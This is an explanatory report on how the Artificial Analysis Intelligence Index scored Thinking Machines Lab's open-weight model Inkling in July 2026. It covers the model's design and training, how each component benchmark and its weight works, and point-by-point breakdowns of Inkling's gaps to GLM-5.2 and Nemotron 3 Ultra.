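# Inkling's standing on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2026

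## What Inkling is and who ranked it

Inkling is a large language model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July 2026 for anyone to download. In *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026), published the same day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 41 points out of 100 on its Intelligence Index, which averages a model's results on several tests. Inkling ranked first among US models with downloadable weights, three points above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but ten points behind GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that is also downloadable. How much these gaps mean depends on how Artificial Analysis tests models, and partly on what Inkling is for.

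### The lab and its business

Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with other former OpenAI employees. As Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company raised $2 billion that year at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a model or product. Nvidia was among the investors. Two co-founders left in early 2026, and the company had around 200 employees when it released Inkling, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines debuts Inkling, a giant open model* (2026).

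The lab's revenue comes from Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a customer's own examples. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) names the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates as a customer that uses Tinker to improve AI performance on financial tasks. Inkling is free to download, but the lab earns money when customers run or fine-tune it on Tinker. The lab presents Inkling as a base for fine-tuning and concedes that stronger models exist. The Intelligence Index measures the model as released, so Inkling's score of 41 doesn't reflect how well customers can adapt it, which is the quality the lab is mainly selling.

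### Size and design

Inkling is a language model with 975 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine the model's output. It uses only about 41 billion of them to process each token (a small chunk of data such as a word or part of a word), whereas an ordinary model uses all of them. Inkling does this with a design called a mixture of experts. In most of its 66 layers, a small component called a router scores 256 separate blocks of parameters, the "experts", and picks the six with the highest scores for that token. Two more experts process every token. The layer adds up the outputs of these eight experts, weighted by their scores, and passes the result to the next layer.

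Inkling selects about 41 billion parameters separately for each token, so a long answer can use far more of the model than a single token does. News accounts sometimes describe the 41 billion, slightly inaccurately, as the part Inkling uses for a given task. Computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, but the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total.

Raschka, who studied the released configuration, calculates that about 4.2% of Inkling's parameters are active and compares it with similar models. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active, while Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion in total and 32 billion active. Inkling is larger than GLM-5.2 overall and has almost the same number of active parameters, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain why it scored ten points lower.

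Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists text, images and audio as inputs and text as the only output. The model can take up to a million tokens in a single input. Few open-weight models accept audio, but this ability did little to raise Inkling's rank because the index mainly tests English text and Artificial Analysis scores speech separately.

### Training, and the data from Kimi K2.5

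Inkling first learned general patterns from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, a phase called pretraining. Post-training then taught it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This phase began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Thinking Machines Lab said in its release post that other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, had generated those examples. Training one model on another's output is a form of distillation.

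The lab then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model made more than 30 million attempts over two long runs. Inkling's score on reasoning tests kept out of the training data rose log-linearly throughout, gaining roughly the same number of points with each doubling of training.

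Axios put the Kimi data in the "final training phase" and The Next Web put it at the start of Inkling's training, but both were describing the first step of post-training. The lab says this step took a small fraction of the compute and reinforcement learning took most of it. The step's share of compute is an imperfect measure of its influence, because imitation in this step sets the habits from which the much longer reinforcement learning stage starts. Inkling is American in that an American lab trained it from the ground up, but it had some Chinese help. The lab told reporters that its next model will not use such help.

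### What "open" covers

Inkling is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with the code and enough information about the data for outsiders to understand how its makers built it and try to rebuild it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* describes general practices across the company's models. It mentions public internet content, third-party data and synthetic data but identifies no dataset. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Inkling* (2026), found "almost nothing of interest" in the document, though he welcomed Inkling as a viable new US contender.

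Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification. The lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also claims to bind everyone who downloads the weights or any modified version of them. Among other things, it forbids fully automated decisions that affect a person's rights in areas such as credit, employment or housing, and the lab may change the terms at any time. On the lab's page for the model at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, a user objected that a model with such conditions should not carry a plain Apache label. Another user, xlr8harder, posted an independent copy, *Inkling*, with a notice that the policy is not part of the Apache licence and that the copy imposes no such conditions.

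None of this affects the 41 points. Artificial Analysis grades transparency in a separate Openness Index, which runs from 0 to 18 and covers training data, methods, code and licensing. In its ranking of US open-weight models, openness determines only which models are eligible.

### Artificial Analysis

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023 and opened its website in January 2024. The company, now based in San Francisco, tests AI models, the cloud services that run them and the chips underneath, and publishes many of the results for free. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview from the start of that year, the founders said they don't simply collect the scores that labs publish because each lab prompts its models differently, and small choices can move a result by several points. Hill-Smith cited Google, which gave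 Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples per topic on a well-known knowledge test and so got a score above GPT-4's.

The company earns its income mainly from businesses that subscribe to its reports on choosing and deploying AI, and from businesses and AI developers that pay for private testing. Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website", but a lab in the public ranking can also be a paying customer, which gives Artificial Analysis some reason not to upset it. The company has a partial safeguard, which the founders call their mystery shopper policy. When a lab supplies private access to a model, Artificial Analysis also registers accounts under other names and repeats the tests on the public service, to check that the lab has not submitted a better model than it sells.

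The safeguard matters for Inkling because Artificial Analysis must have had access to the model before the public did. Thinking Machines Lab's launch-day post already contained Artificial Analysis's scores for it on six tests. Since the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can now repeat the tests, which is not possible with a closed model.

Artificial Analysis lists eight individual backers, among them Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo and Clem Delangue. Some have interests in the industry the firm measures. D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, and Delangue co-founded Hugging Face. DeepLearning.AI, Ng's education company, disclosed his investment when it covered an earlier version of the index in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Shawn Wang, who hosted the Latent Space interview under the name swyx, is also a backer, so the fullest public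 account of the firm's independence is a conversation between its founders and one of their investors. These ties are a reason to look for evidence beyond the index, though they don't show that anyone distorted Inkling's score.

### How the tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The simplest kind asks questions that have known answers, and the usual measure is pass@1, the share of attempts that are right when the model gets one try at each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the calculation for tests that it runs several times:

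pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of attempts across all repeats, and each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If a model tries 100 questions three times each and gets 150 of the 300 attempts right, its pass@1 is 50%.

The firm repeats its tests because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Hill-Smith said in the interview that it does so until the index is accurate to within about one point either way, at 95% confidence. If that also held for the version in force in July, and if the errors of two models are independent, the margin on the difference between them is about 1.4 points. Inkling's three-point lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra would then be too large to attribute to chance, and the ten-point gap to GLM-5.2 even more clearly so. This margin covers only the variation from rerunning the same tests, and a different choice of tests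 could change the scores by much more.

Labs also aim at whatever the best-known benchmarks measure. Hill-Smith called this the biggest conceptual problem in the field, because scores can rise without a matching gain in general ability. Thinking Machines Lab tracked Inkling's progress on reasoning tests that included Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, sets of expert-level questions that Artificial Analysis had also used in its index. Tracking a test is not the same as training on it, but it let the lab see, as it worked, how the model was doing on questions that outsiders would later use to judge it.

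An agentic test gives the model a job to finish, such as repairing software or preparing a spreadsheet from a folder of documents. The model must act, look at the result and decide what to do next, often dozens of times. It works through a harness, which is software that passes its commands to a terminal or web browser, returns the results and stops the run at a limit. Artificial Analysis built a harness called Stirrup. The version its founders described allowed up to 100 turns and offered code execution, web search and a file system. A model can do better in one harness than in another, so agentic scores are safest to compare when every model used the same one.

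Results also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Inkling to write more or less on request, by varying the penalty for each generated token along with the effort level stated in the instructions. The lab's launch results use a setting of 0.99, close to the maximum. At lower settings, the model costs less to run and is generally less accurate.

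Some work has no single right answer. For GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks such as writing reports and building spreadsheets, Artificial Analysis shows a judge, itself an AI model, two models' work on the same task and asks which is better. It turns many such verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the conventional scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

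P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

At launch, Inkling had an Elo rating of 1238 on GDPval-AA, compared with 1190 for Kimi K2.6, a newer model than the one that supplied some of Inkling's training data. With a 48-point lead, Inkling would be expected to win about 57 of 100 comparisons, counting ties as half a win (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.12)) ≈ 0.57). This is a modest edge; a 400-point lead would mean odds of ten to one. An Elo rating has meaning only relative to other ratings, since adding the same amount to all of them would leave the odds unchanged. Artificial Analysis therefore has to rescale the ratings before including them in its 0-to-100 index.

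## How the July 2026 index turned nine tests into one score

Inkling's 41 points are a weighted average of its results on nine tests. Artificial Analysis changes the mix of tests every few months. On 16 June 2026, a month before Inkling's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index, which stayed in force until 6 August. The calculation is simple:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

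Each s is a model's score on one component, from 0 to 100, and each w is that component's share of the total weight. The sum has ten terms because one of the nine tests, AA-Omniscience, supplies two scores.

The previous version, from January, weighted four categories equally: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. Version 4.1 raised agents to 34%, cut general to 18% and set coding and scientific reasoning at 24% each. The firm also replaced two agentic tests with harder ones and dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because the leading models' scores had become too similar to distinguish the models.

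### The agentic tests

GDPval-AA v2 has the largest weight, 20%. It uses 220 public tasks that OpenAI assembled from 44 occupations, and each task requires finished files such as documents, slides or spreadsheets. In one example from Artificial Analysis, the model must draw a stage plot for a band, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top and the monitor speakers numbered counterclockwise from stage right. The model works in Stirrup, and version 4.1 raised the limit from 100 turns to 250. Models that accept images can also look at image files.

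For each comparison, the firm picks one AI judge from a panel of three and gives it the two anonymous submissions and the task's reference files. After a first round of varied pairings, the firm mostly matches models with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative. The firm did not name the judges in its June announcement. When it updated the panel in September, it chose one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

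τ³-Banking, with 14% of the weight, simulates customer support at a financial technology company. Another language model plays the customer. The tested model has to find the relevant rules in about 700 interlinked policy documents, some 195,000 tokens in all, and then change the customer's account through a series of tool calls. Some of the tools appear only in the documents, so a model that doesn't read far enough will not know that they exist. Scoring depends mainly on the state of the company's database at the end, for example whether the model opened a dispute or issued a provisional credit. A polite conversation that leaves the wrong entry in the database fails.

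Terminal-Bench 2.1 makes up 16% of the index. Artificial Analysis classes it as a coding test, but it is also agentic, and counting it, agentic work makes up half of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* lists 89 tasks covering software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. Tasks in an earlier edition included setting up a web server for Git, modernising a COBOL program and installing Windows XP. Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues explain in *Terminal-Bench* that each task comes with its own computer environment, a human-written solution and a set of automatic tests. A task counts as solved only if the model passes every test.

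Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench mostly fixed existing tasks. The data company Snorkel AI describes fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks. In some, outside software had changed since the test was built. Others gave valid solutions too little time or memory, or had instructions that didn't match the tests. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times in a harness called Terminus 2, which gives every model the same conditions, but not necessarily the ones in which it performs best. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex tool and 78.2% with Terminus 2.

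### The other six tests

Humanity's Last Exam, at 12%, is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Leading models got these questions wrong when the test was being put together. Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 text-only questions. Most need a short written answer that can be phrased in several correct ways, so a language model checks whether it matches the official answer. In July that model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released two years earlier.

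GPQA Diamond (6%) has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get about 65% right, and skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access. A short program extracts the chosen letter, so grading doesn't require a judge. With four options per question, random guessing would earn about 25%, or 1.5 points on the index.

CritPt (6%) consists of 70 original, research-level physics problems. The model works through a problem and then, in a separate step, puts its answer into a fixed code format. The answer can be a number, a formula or a Python function, and the test's authors grade it on their own server. Artificial Analysis makes five attempts at each problem. Inkling's 5.4% corresponds to 19 correct attempts out of 350.

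SciCode (8%) also covers science but tests programming. It breaks 80 laboratory problems from 16 disciplines into 288 steps. For each step, the model gets background written by scientists and has to write a working Python function. Automatic tests run the code, and the model earns credit for each step separately.

AA-LCR (6%) tests reasoning over long documents. Each of its 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of material, such as company reports, legal texts or government consultations, and answering usually requires combining several passages. In July, another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, checked the answers against the official ones.

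AA-Omniscience asked 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded the answers. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, has a weight of 8%. The other 4% goes to the non-hallucination rate:

Non-hallucination rate = 1 − wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. Inkling answered 40% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 40 right and 38 wrong, and it declined or partially answered the other 22. According to the rates Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, GLM-5.2 got only about 25 right but also only 21 wrong. Inkling's much higher hallucination rate offsets its much higher accuracy, so the two models earn almost the same from this test, 4.7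 points for Inkling and 4.9 for GLM-5.2.

These weights discourage wild guessing, because a right answer improves accuracy but a wrong one raises the hallucination rate. At Inkling's July scores, answering a question it would otherwise decline raises the index only if the answer has more than about a 64% chance of being right.

### From an Elo rating to a percentage

Nine of the ten components are percentages already. Artificial Analysis converts the tenth, the Elo rating from GDPval-AA, with a fixed formula:

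GDPval-AA score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0% and ratings above 2500 count as 100%. Inkling's rating of 1238 becomes (1238 − 500) / 2000 = 0.369, or 36.9%. This percentage is the rating's position in a range that the firm chose, not the share of tasks that Inkling completed.

Artificial Analysis's current methodology gives this formula for a newer test, AA-Briefcase, but describes the GDPval-AA rating only as "frozen & scaled". Inkling's published total can be used to check whether the same formula applied to GDPval-AA in July. The other nine components add up to 33.4 points, which leaves 7.3 of the published 40.7 for GDPval-AA, and the formula gives 7.4. Dividing the rating by 2000 without first subtracting 500 would bring the total to 45.8, which is 5.1 points above the published figure.

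"Frozen" means the index keeps the rating a model had when the firm added it, as VentureBeat reported of version 4.0. Elo ratings shift whenever new models join the comparisons, so without freezing, an old model's index score would change even if the model stayed the same. The drawback is that two models added months apart have ratings based on different sets of opponents.

Version 4.1 also set human experts' performance at 1000, which converts to 25%. On the conventional Elo scale, Inkling's 238-point lead over that baseline implies that the judges would prefer its work in about 80 of 100 comparisons. This doesn't show that Inkling does office work better than professionals, because the judges are language models that look at files and don't have to use a spreadsheet or answer to a client for its mistakes. The ratings are more useful for comparing models with each other, which is how the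 index uses them.

### Adding up Inkling's score

The table shows each of Inkling's July scores multiplied by its weight. The Terminal-Bench score comes from *Thinking Machines* (2026), a page where OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, lists Artificial Analysis's results for Inkling.

| Component | Weight | Inkling's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 36.9 | 7.38 |
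| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 55.1 | 8.82 |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 23.7 | 3.32 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 29.7 | 3.56 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 40.0 | 3.20 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 36.9 | 1.48 |
| SciCode | 8% | 46.1 | 3.69 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 87.2 | 5.23 |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 63.3 | 3.80 |
| CritPt | 6% | 5.4 | 0.32 |
| Total | 100% | | 40.80 |

The total is 0.1 points above the published 40.7, a gap that rounding and the frozen Elo rating could explain. The components other than Terminal-Bench add up to 32.0 points, so the published total implies a Terminal-Bench score of about 55%, which agrees with OpenRouter's 55.1%. Averaging that 55.1% with July's SciCode score, counting Terminal-Bench twice, also gives the Coding Index of 52.1 shown on the same page.

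The weights also determine how much a model has to improve to gain one point on the index. On GDPval-AA it needs 100 more Elo points. On Terminal-Bench it needs 6.25 more percentage points, or between five and six more solved tasks out of 89. On CritPt it needs almost 17 more percentage points, so Inkling would have to quadruple its score.

GPQA, weighted at 6%, added more to Inkling's score than τ³-Banking, weighted at 14%. Most strong models score high on GPQA and low on τ³-Banking, so this doesn't show that Inkling is better at science questions than at customer service, compared with other models. At launch, Artificial Analysis singled out agentic work as one of Inkling's strengths. A test affects the ranking through the differences between models' scores, so a heavily weighted test on which all models score alike matters less than its weight suggests.

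The June shift toward agentic work lowered Inkling's score. It averages about 31% in the agents category, 52% in coding, 38% in scientific reasoning and 47% in the general category. If Artificial Analysis had kept these tests but given each category a quarter of the weight, as it did before June, Inkling would have scored about 42.2. Other models' scores would have changed too, so its rank might have stayed the same.

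### Weaknesses of the design

Office and customer-service work make up 34% of the index, so the score is more useful to a company that wants to automate such work than to someone who needs a model for translation, teaching or creative writing, which the index does not test directly. Even for office work, the result depends on the choice of tasks. A week after Inkling's launch, Artificial Analysis published *How Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026), with results from AA-Briefcase, a private test that was not part of version 4.1 of the index. In this test, models work through business projects with thousands of input files. Inkling ranked below Nemotron 3 Ultra, the American model it had just beaten on the index.

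Language models grade GDPval-AA, Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR, which together carry half of the weight. On the last three, the grader only decides whether an answer agrees with a known one, which people can check fairly easily. GDPval-AA is harder to grade because the grader has to judge quality. A language model may favour work that resembles its own, so Artificial Analysis hides the models' names and uses judges from several labs. Any remaining bias would probably help models from the judges' own labs. That matters when comparing Inkling with closed models from those labs, but it should matter less in comparisons among Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.2.

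Grading mistakes measurably affected scores. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for three tests and adopted a corrected version of τ³-Banking, because the old one had wrongly scored some runs in which a model went off course and then recovered. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but one gained 2.7 points, almost as much as Inkling's lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra. In September, the firm corrected the official answers to 16 of the 100 AA-LCR questions. It also raised the time limit for SciCode programs from one minute to five, because some correct code had run too slowly to pass. Inkling's AA-LCR score on OpenRouter's later listing is 77.3%, up from 63.3% in July. Under the July weights, that increase would add 0.8 points to its index score, though other models gained from the corrections too.

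Contamination is harder to measure. It happens when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it should have to work out. Eight of the nine tests, with 88% of the weight, use tasks that anyone can download. For the ninth, AA-Omniscience, the firm had published only 600 of the 6,000 questions. Among the public tests, the risk is higher for GPQA, where a model only has to memorise a letter for each question, than for GDPval-AA, where a task has no single correct file.

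Terminal-Bench tasks come with worked solutions. The research group Epoch AI notes that the task files also contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers check whether the test is in their training data. This works only if a lab looks for the string, and copies of a solution elsewhere on the internet may not include it. Thinking Machines Lab names none of its training datasets, so outsiders cannot rule out that Inkling was trained on test material. The same is true of any competitor that keeps its data private. This would affect the ranking only if some models were trained on more of the tests than others.

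The index does not test Inkling's ability to understand audio, and images count for little. Artificial Analysis leaves out the picture questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so Inkling's ability to understand images helps mainly in GDPval-AA, where it can open image files.

The firm's methodology states no margin of error for the index, so the best available figure is still the one its founders gave before version 4.1 existed, about one point either way. The weights make that plausible. If the errors on the ten components are independent, they combine as follows:

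Margin of index = √((w₁m₁)² + (w₂m₂)² + … + (w₁₀m₁₀)²)

Each m is the margin of error on one component. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists margins of about two points for individual models. If every component had a margin of two to three points, the index would have a margin of 0.7 to 1.1 points, because errors in different tests partly cancel.

Two firms can run the same test and get results that differ by more than this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the Terminus 2 harness, Artificial Analysis measured Inkling at 55.1%, while Vals AI, another testing company, measured 47.6%. The effort setting, time limits or hosting service could each explain some of the gap. The lower figure would reduce Inkling's index score from 40.8 to 39.6, still above Nemotron 3 Ultra's 38. A fair comparison would also need Nemotron's result under the same conditions, which might lower its score too.

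## Where Inkling ranked and where it lost points

Inkling became the highest-scoring American open-weight model on the day of its release, but five Chinese open-weight models already scored higher. The table compares the scores Artificial Analysis published for US models on 15 July with its mid-June scores for Chinese models, most of them from *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). All scores are from version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index.

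| Open-weight model | Developer | Country | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | 51 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | China | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | China | 43 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 42 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | US | 41 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | US | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | US | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | US | 24 |

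Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, was the only US model in the table anywhere near Inkling's size. Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion and gpt-oss-120b about 120 billion. Nemotron had ranked first among US models for six weeks. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it 47.7 points on the older version 4.0 of the index, where Kimi K2.6 had 53.9. Both models' scores fell by about ten points in June because Artificial Analysis changed the tests and their weights.

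The best closed models were much further ahead. In *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published two days after Inkling's release, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points, 19 more than Inkling, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second with 59. Claude Opus 4.8 had 56, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had 54, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had 51, level with GLM-5.2.

### Changes to the ranking before the end of July

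GLM-5.2 remained the best open-weight model for only twelve days after Inkling's release. On 16 July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which scored 57, third among all models. At first, customers could use it only through hosted services. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that developers could not run or inspect the model themselves until the download, which Moonshot had promised for 27 July. The company kept to that date, as Willison (2026) recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Inkling.

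The gap between the best Chinese and the best American open-weight model changed three times in six weeks. It was 6 points on 16 June, when DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3 led with 44, and grew to 13 a day later, when GLM-5.2 arrived. Inkling then cut it to 10, and Kimi K3 widened it to 16.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling Small on 30 July. The model scored 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), and its entry on the American list moved Nemotron 3 Ultra down to third. Inkling Small has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token, both less than a third of Inkling's figures.

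Two other Chinese releases came too late or were too incomplete to affect Inkling's standing in July. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, on 19 July (Tunguz, 2026). DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash, which appears in Willison's *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* (2026), has 31 July in its name. The earlier V4 Flash had scored 40, one point below Inkling.

### The ten points behind GLM-5.2

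Because the index is a weighted average, each test's share of the gap between two models is easy to work out:

Share of gap = weight × (Inkling's score − other model's score)

The table applies this to GLM-5.2. The last column is calculated from published scores; Artificial Analysis did not publish such a breakdown. GLM-5.2's results come from Artificial Analysis, except for τ³-Banking, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, where Thinking Machines Lab's model card gives more exact figures.

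| Component | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Index points for Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 55.1% | 78% | −3.66 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1238 Elo | 1524 Elo | −2.86 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 36.9% | 71.9% | −1.40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.7% | 40.1% | −1.25 |
| CritPt | 5.4% | 21% | −0.94 |
| AA-LCR | 63.3% | 71% | −0.46 |
| τ³-Banking | 23.7% | 26.8% | −0.43 |
| SciCode | 46.1% | 50% | −0.31 |
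| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 89.5% | −0.14 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 40.0% | 25.1% | +1.19 |
| Total | | | −10.26 |

The same scores give GLM-5.2 a total of 51.1, in line with its published 51, so the breakdown is probably close to the real one. Thinking Machines Lab lists GLM-5.2's GDPval-AA rating as 1514 instead of 1524, which would shrink the gap by only 0.1 points.

Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA together account for 6.5 of the ten points between Inkling and GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5.2 solved about 20 more of the 89 tasks than Inkling in an average run. On GDPval-AA, its lead of 286 Elo points means the AI judges would be expected to prefer its work in about 84 of 100 comparisons with Inkling. Both benchmarks test agentic work, which Inkling's launch announcement advertised as a strength. That was true against some rivals, but not against GLM-5.2.

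The most lopsided result was in physics, where Inkling solved CritPt problems in 19 of 350 attempts, while GLM-5.2's 21% corresponds to about 74. CritPt counts for only 6% of the index, so this gap lowered Inkling's score by less than a point relative to GLM-5.2's. The two models were close on customer service, where they differed by about 15 of 485 attempts on τ³-Banking, which could be chance.

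GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, has the same number of total and active parameters and scored 40. Subtracting the gains that Artificial Analysis reported for GLM-5.2 gives GLM-5.1 about 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, 5% on CritPt and 62% on AA-LCR, all within two percentage points of Inkling. GLM-5.1 was better than Inkling on Terminal-Bench, at about 62%, and much worse on τ³-Banking, at about 12%. Overall, Inkling performed roughly as well as GLM-5.1, which Z.ai then improved by eleven points without making the model bigger. Some of that gain may have come from longer reasoning, since GLM-5.2 generates far more text per task than GLM-5.1 or Inkling.

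GLM-5.2's ten-point lead over Inkling is about seven times the 1.4-point margin of error, and it doesn't depend on any single test. With the remaining weights scaled up to 100%, the lead is 7.9 points without Terminal-Bench, about 9 without GDPval-AA, and 5.8 without either. It is 9.9 points if the four categories are weighted equally, as they were before June. GLM-5.2 scored higher on nine of the ten components, so Inkling would rank ahead of GLM-5.2 only if the index gave factual accuracy a very large weight.

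### The three-point lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra

The lead over Nemotron can be broken down in the same way, but Nemotron's scores come from several sources. Thinking Machines Lab's model card gives its results on GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. Artificial Analysis published Nemotron's CritPt score and non-hallucination rate in June. For Terminal-Bench, SciCode and AA-LCR, the table uses results from Nvidia (2026) for the compressed version of the model, which Artificial Analysis used for its published June score. Nemotron's factual accuracy of about 22% follows from its non-hallucination rate and its net score on AA-Omniscience, explained below.

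| Component | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Index points for Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 40.0% | about 21.7% | +1.46 |
| τ³-Banking | 23.7% | 13.8% | +1.39 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1238 Elo | 1164 Elo | +0.74 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.7% | 26.6% | +0.37 |
| SciCode | 46.1% | 43.5% | +0.21 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 55.1% | 53.9% | +0.19 |
| CritPt | 5.4% | 3% | +0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 86.7% | +0.03 |
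| AA-LCR | 63.3% | 65.5% | −0.13 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 36.9% | 71% | −1.36 |
| Total | | | +3.04 |

The two halves of AA-Omniscience nearly cancel out, so τ³-Banking contributes the most to Inkling's lead over Nemotron, supplying almost half of it with 14% of the index's weight. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, each model attempts the 97 banking tasks five times. Inkling succeeded in about 115 of 485 attempts and Nemotron in about 67. If the attempts were independent, chance could explain a difference of up to about five percentage points at 95% confidence. The actual difference is almost ten, so rerunning the test would probably not erase it.

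Differences in how the test was run might explain part of Inkling's lead over Nemotron. On the same banking test, Nvidia reports 19.2% for the compressed model and 22.6% for the full-precision one, while the lab's model card, which used different test software, lists 13.8%. Substituting 19.2% would reduce Inkling's lead from 3.0 to 2.3 points. The scoring fault that Artificial Analysis fixed in August may also have lowered Nemotron's score more than most models' scores, though nobody has published a count of the affected runs.

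With Nvidia's own scores for Nemotron substituted wherever available, Inkling still leads the compressed model by 1.8 points and the full-precision one by 0.8. This comparison is harsh on Inkling because it sets Nvidia's results for its own model against an outside firm's results for Inkling. Raschka warned about such mixtures in Inkling's launch figures: "Small gaps across such setups are hard to interpret." Compression itself matters less, since the full-precision Nemotron scored only half a point higher on the index than the compressed one when Artificial Analysis tested both in June.

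Inkling's lead over Nemotron is therefore probably real on the July tests as Artificial Analysis ran them, but a different set of tests could remove it. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* and *Inkling* pages show the Nvidia model and Inkling both scoring 12 points on the index in force at the end of 2026.

Inkling also ranks above Inkling Small because of τ³-Banking. The smaller model matches Inkling on Terminal-Bench and scores higher on GDPval-AA, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, CritPt and SciCode. But it scores 15% on τ³-Banking, against Inkling's 24%, and answers fewer factual questions correctly. Without the banking test, the two models would be about level, with Inkling Small perhaps slightly ahead. On these results, buyers have little reason to choose the larger model unless they need a customer-service agent or broad factual knowledge.

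### One or two points behind MiMo and Kimi

The ranking just above Inkling is much less certain. Artificial Analysis rounds most index scores to whole numbers. Inkling's unrounded score is 40.7, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 42 could be 41.5 to 42.5 before rounding, so the unrounded difference is between 0.8 and 1.8 points. With a margin of error of about 1.4 points, the two models may be equally good at these tests. Kimi K2.6 is between 1.8 and 2.8 points ahead of Inkling, which is probably more than chance.

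Changes in grading could also reorder models with scores this close. A shift of just under a point, like those that followed Artificial Analysis's August update, would close much of the gap between Inkling and MiMo. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3 led Inkling by about as much as Inkling led Nemotron. If Inkling's lead over Nemotron, another American model, is meaningful, then so are the two Chinese models' leads over Inkling.

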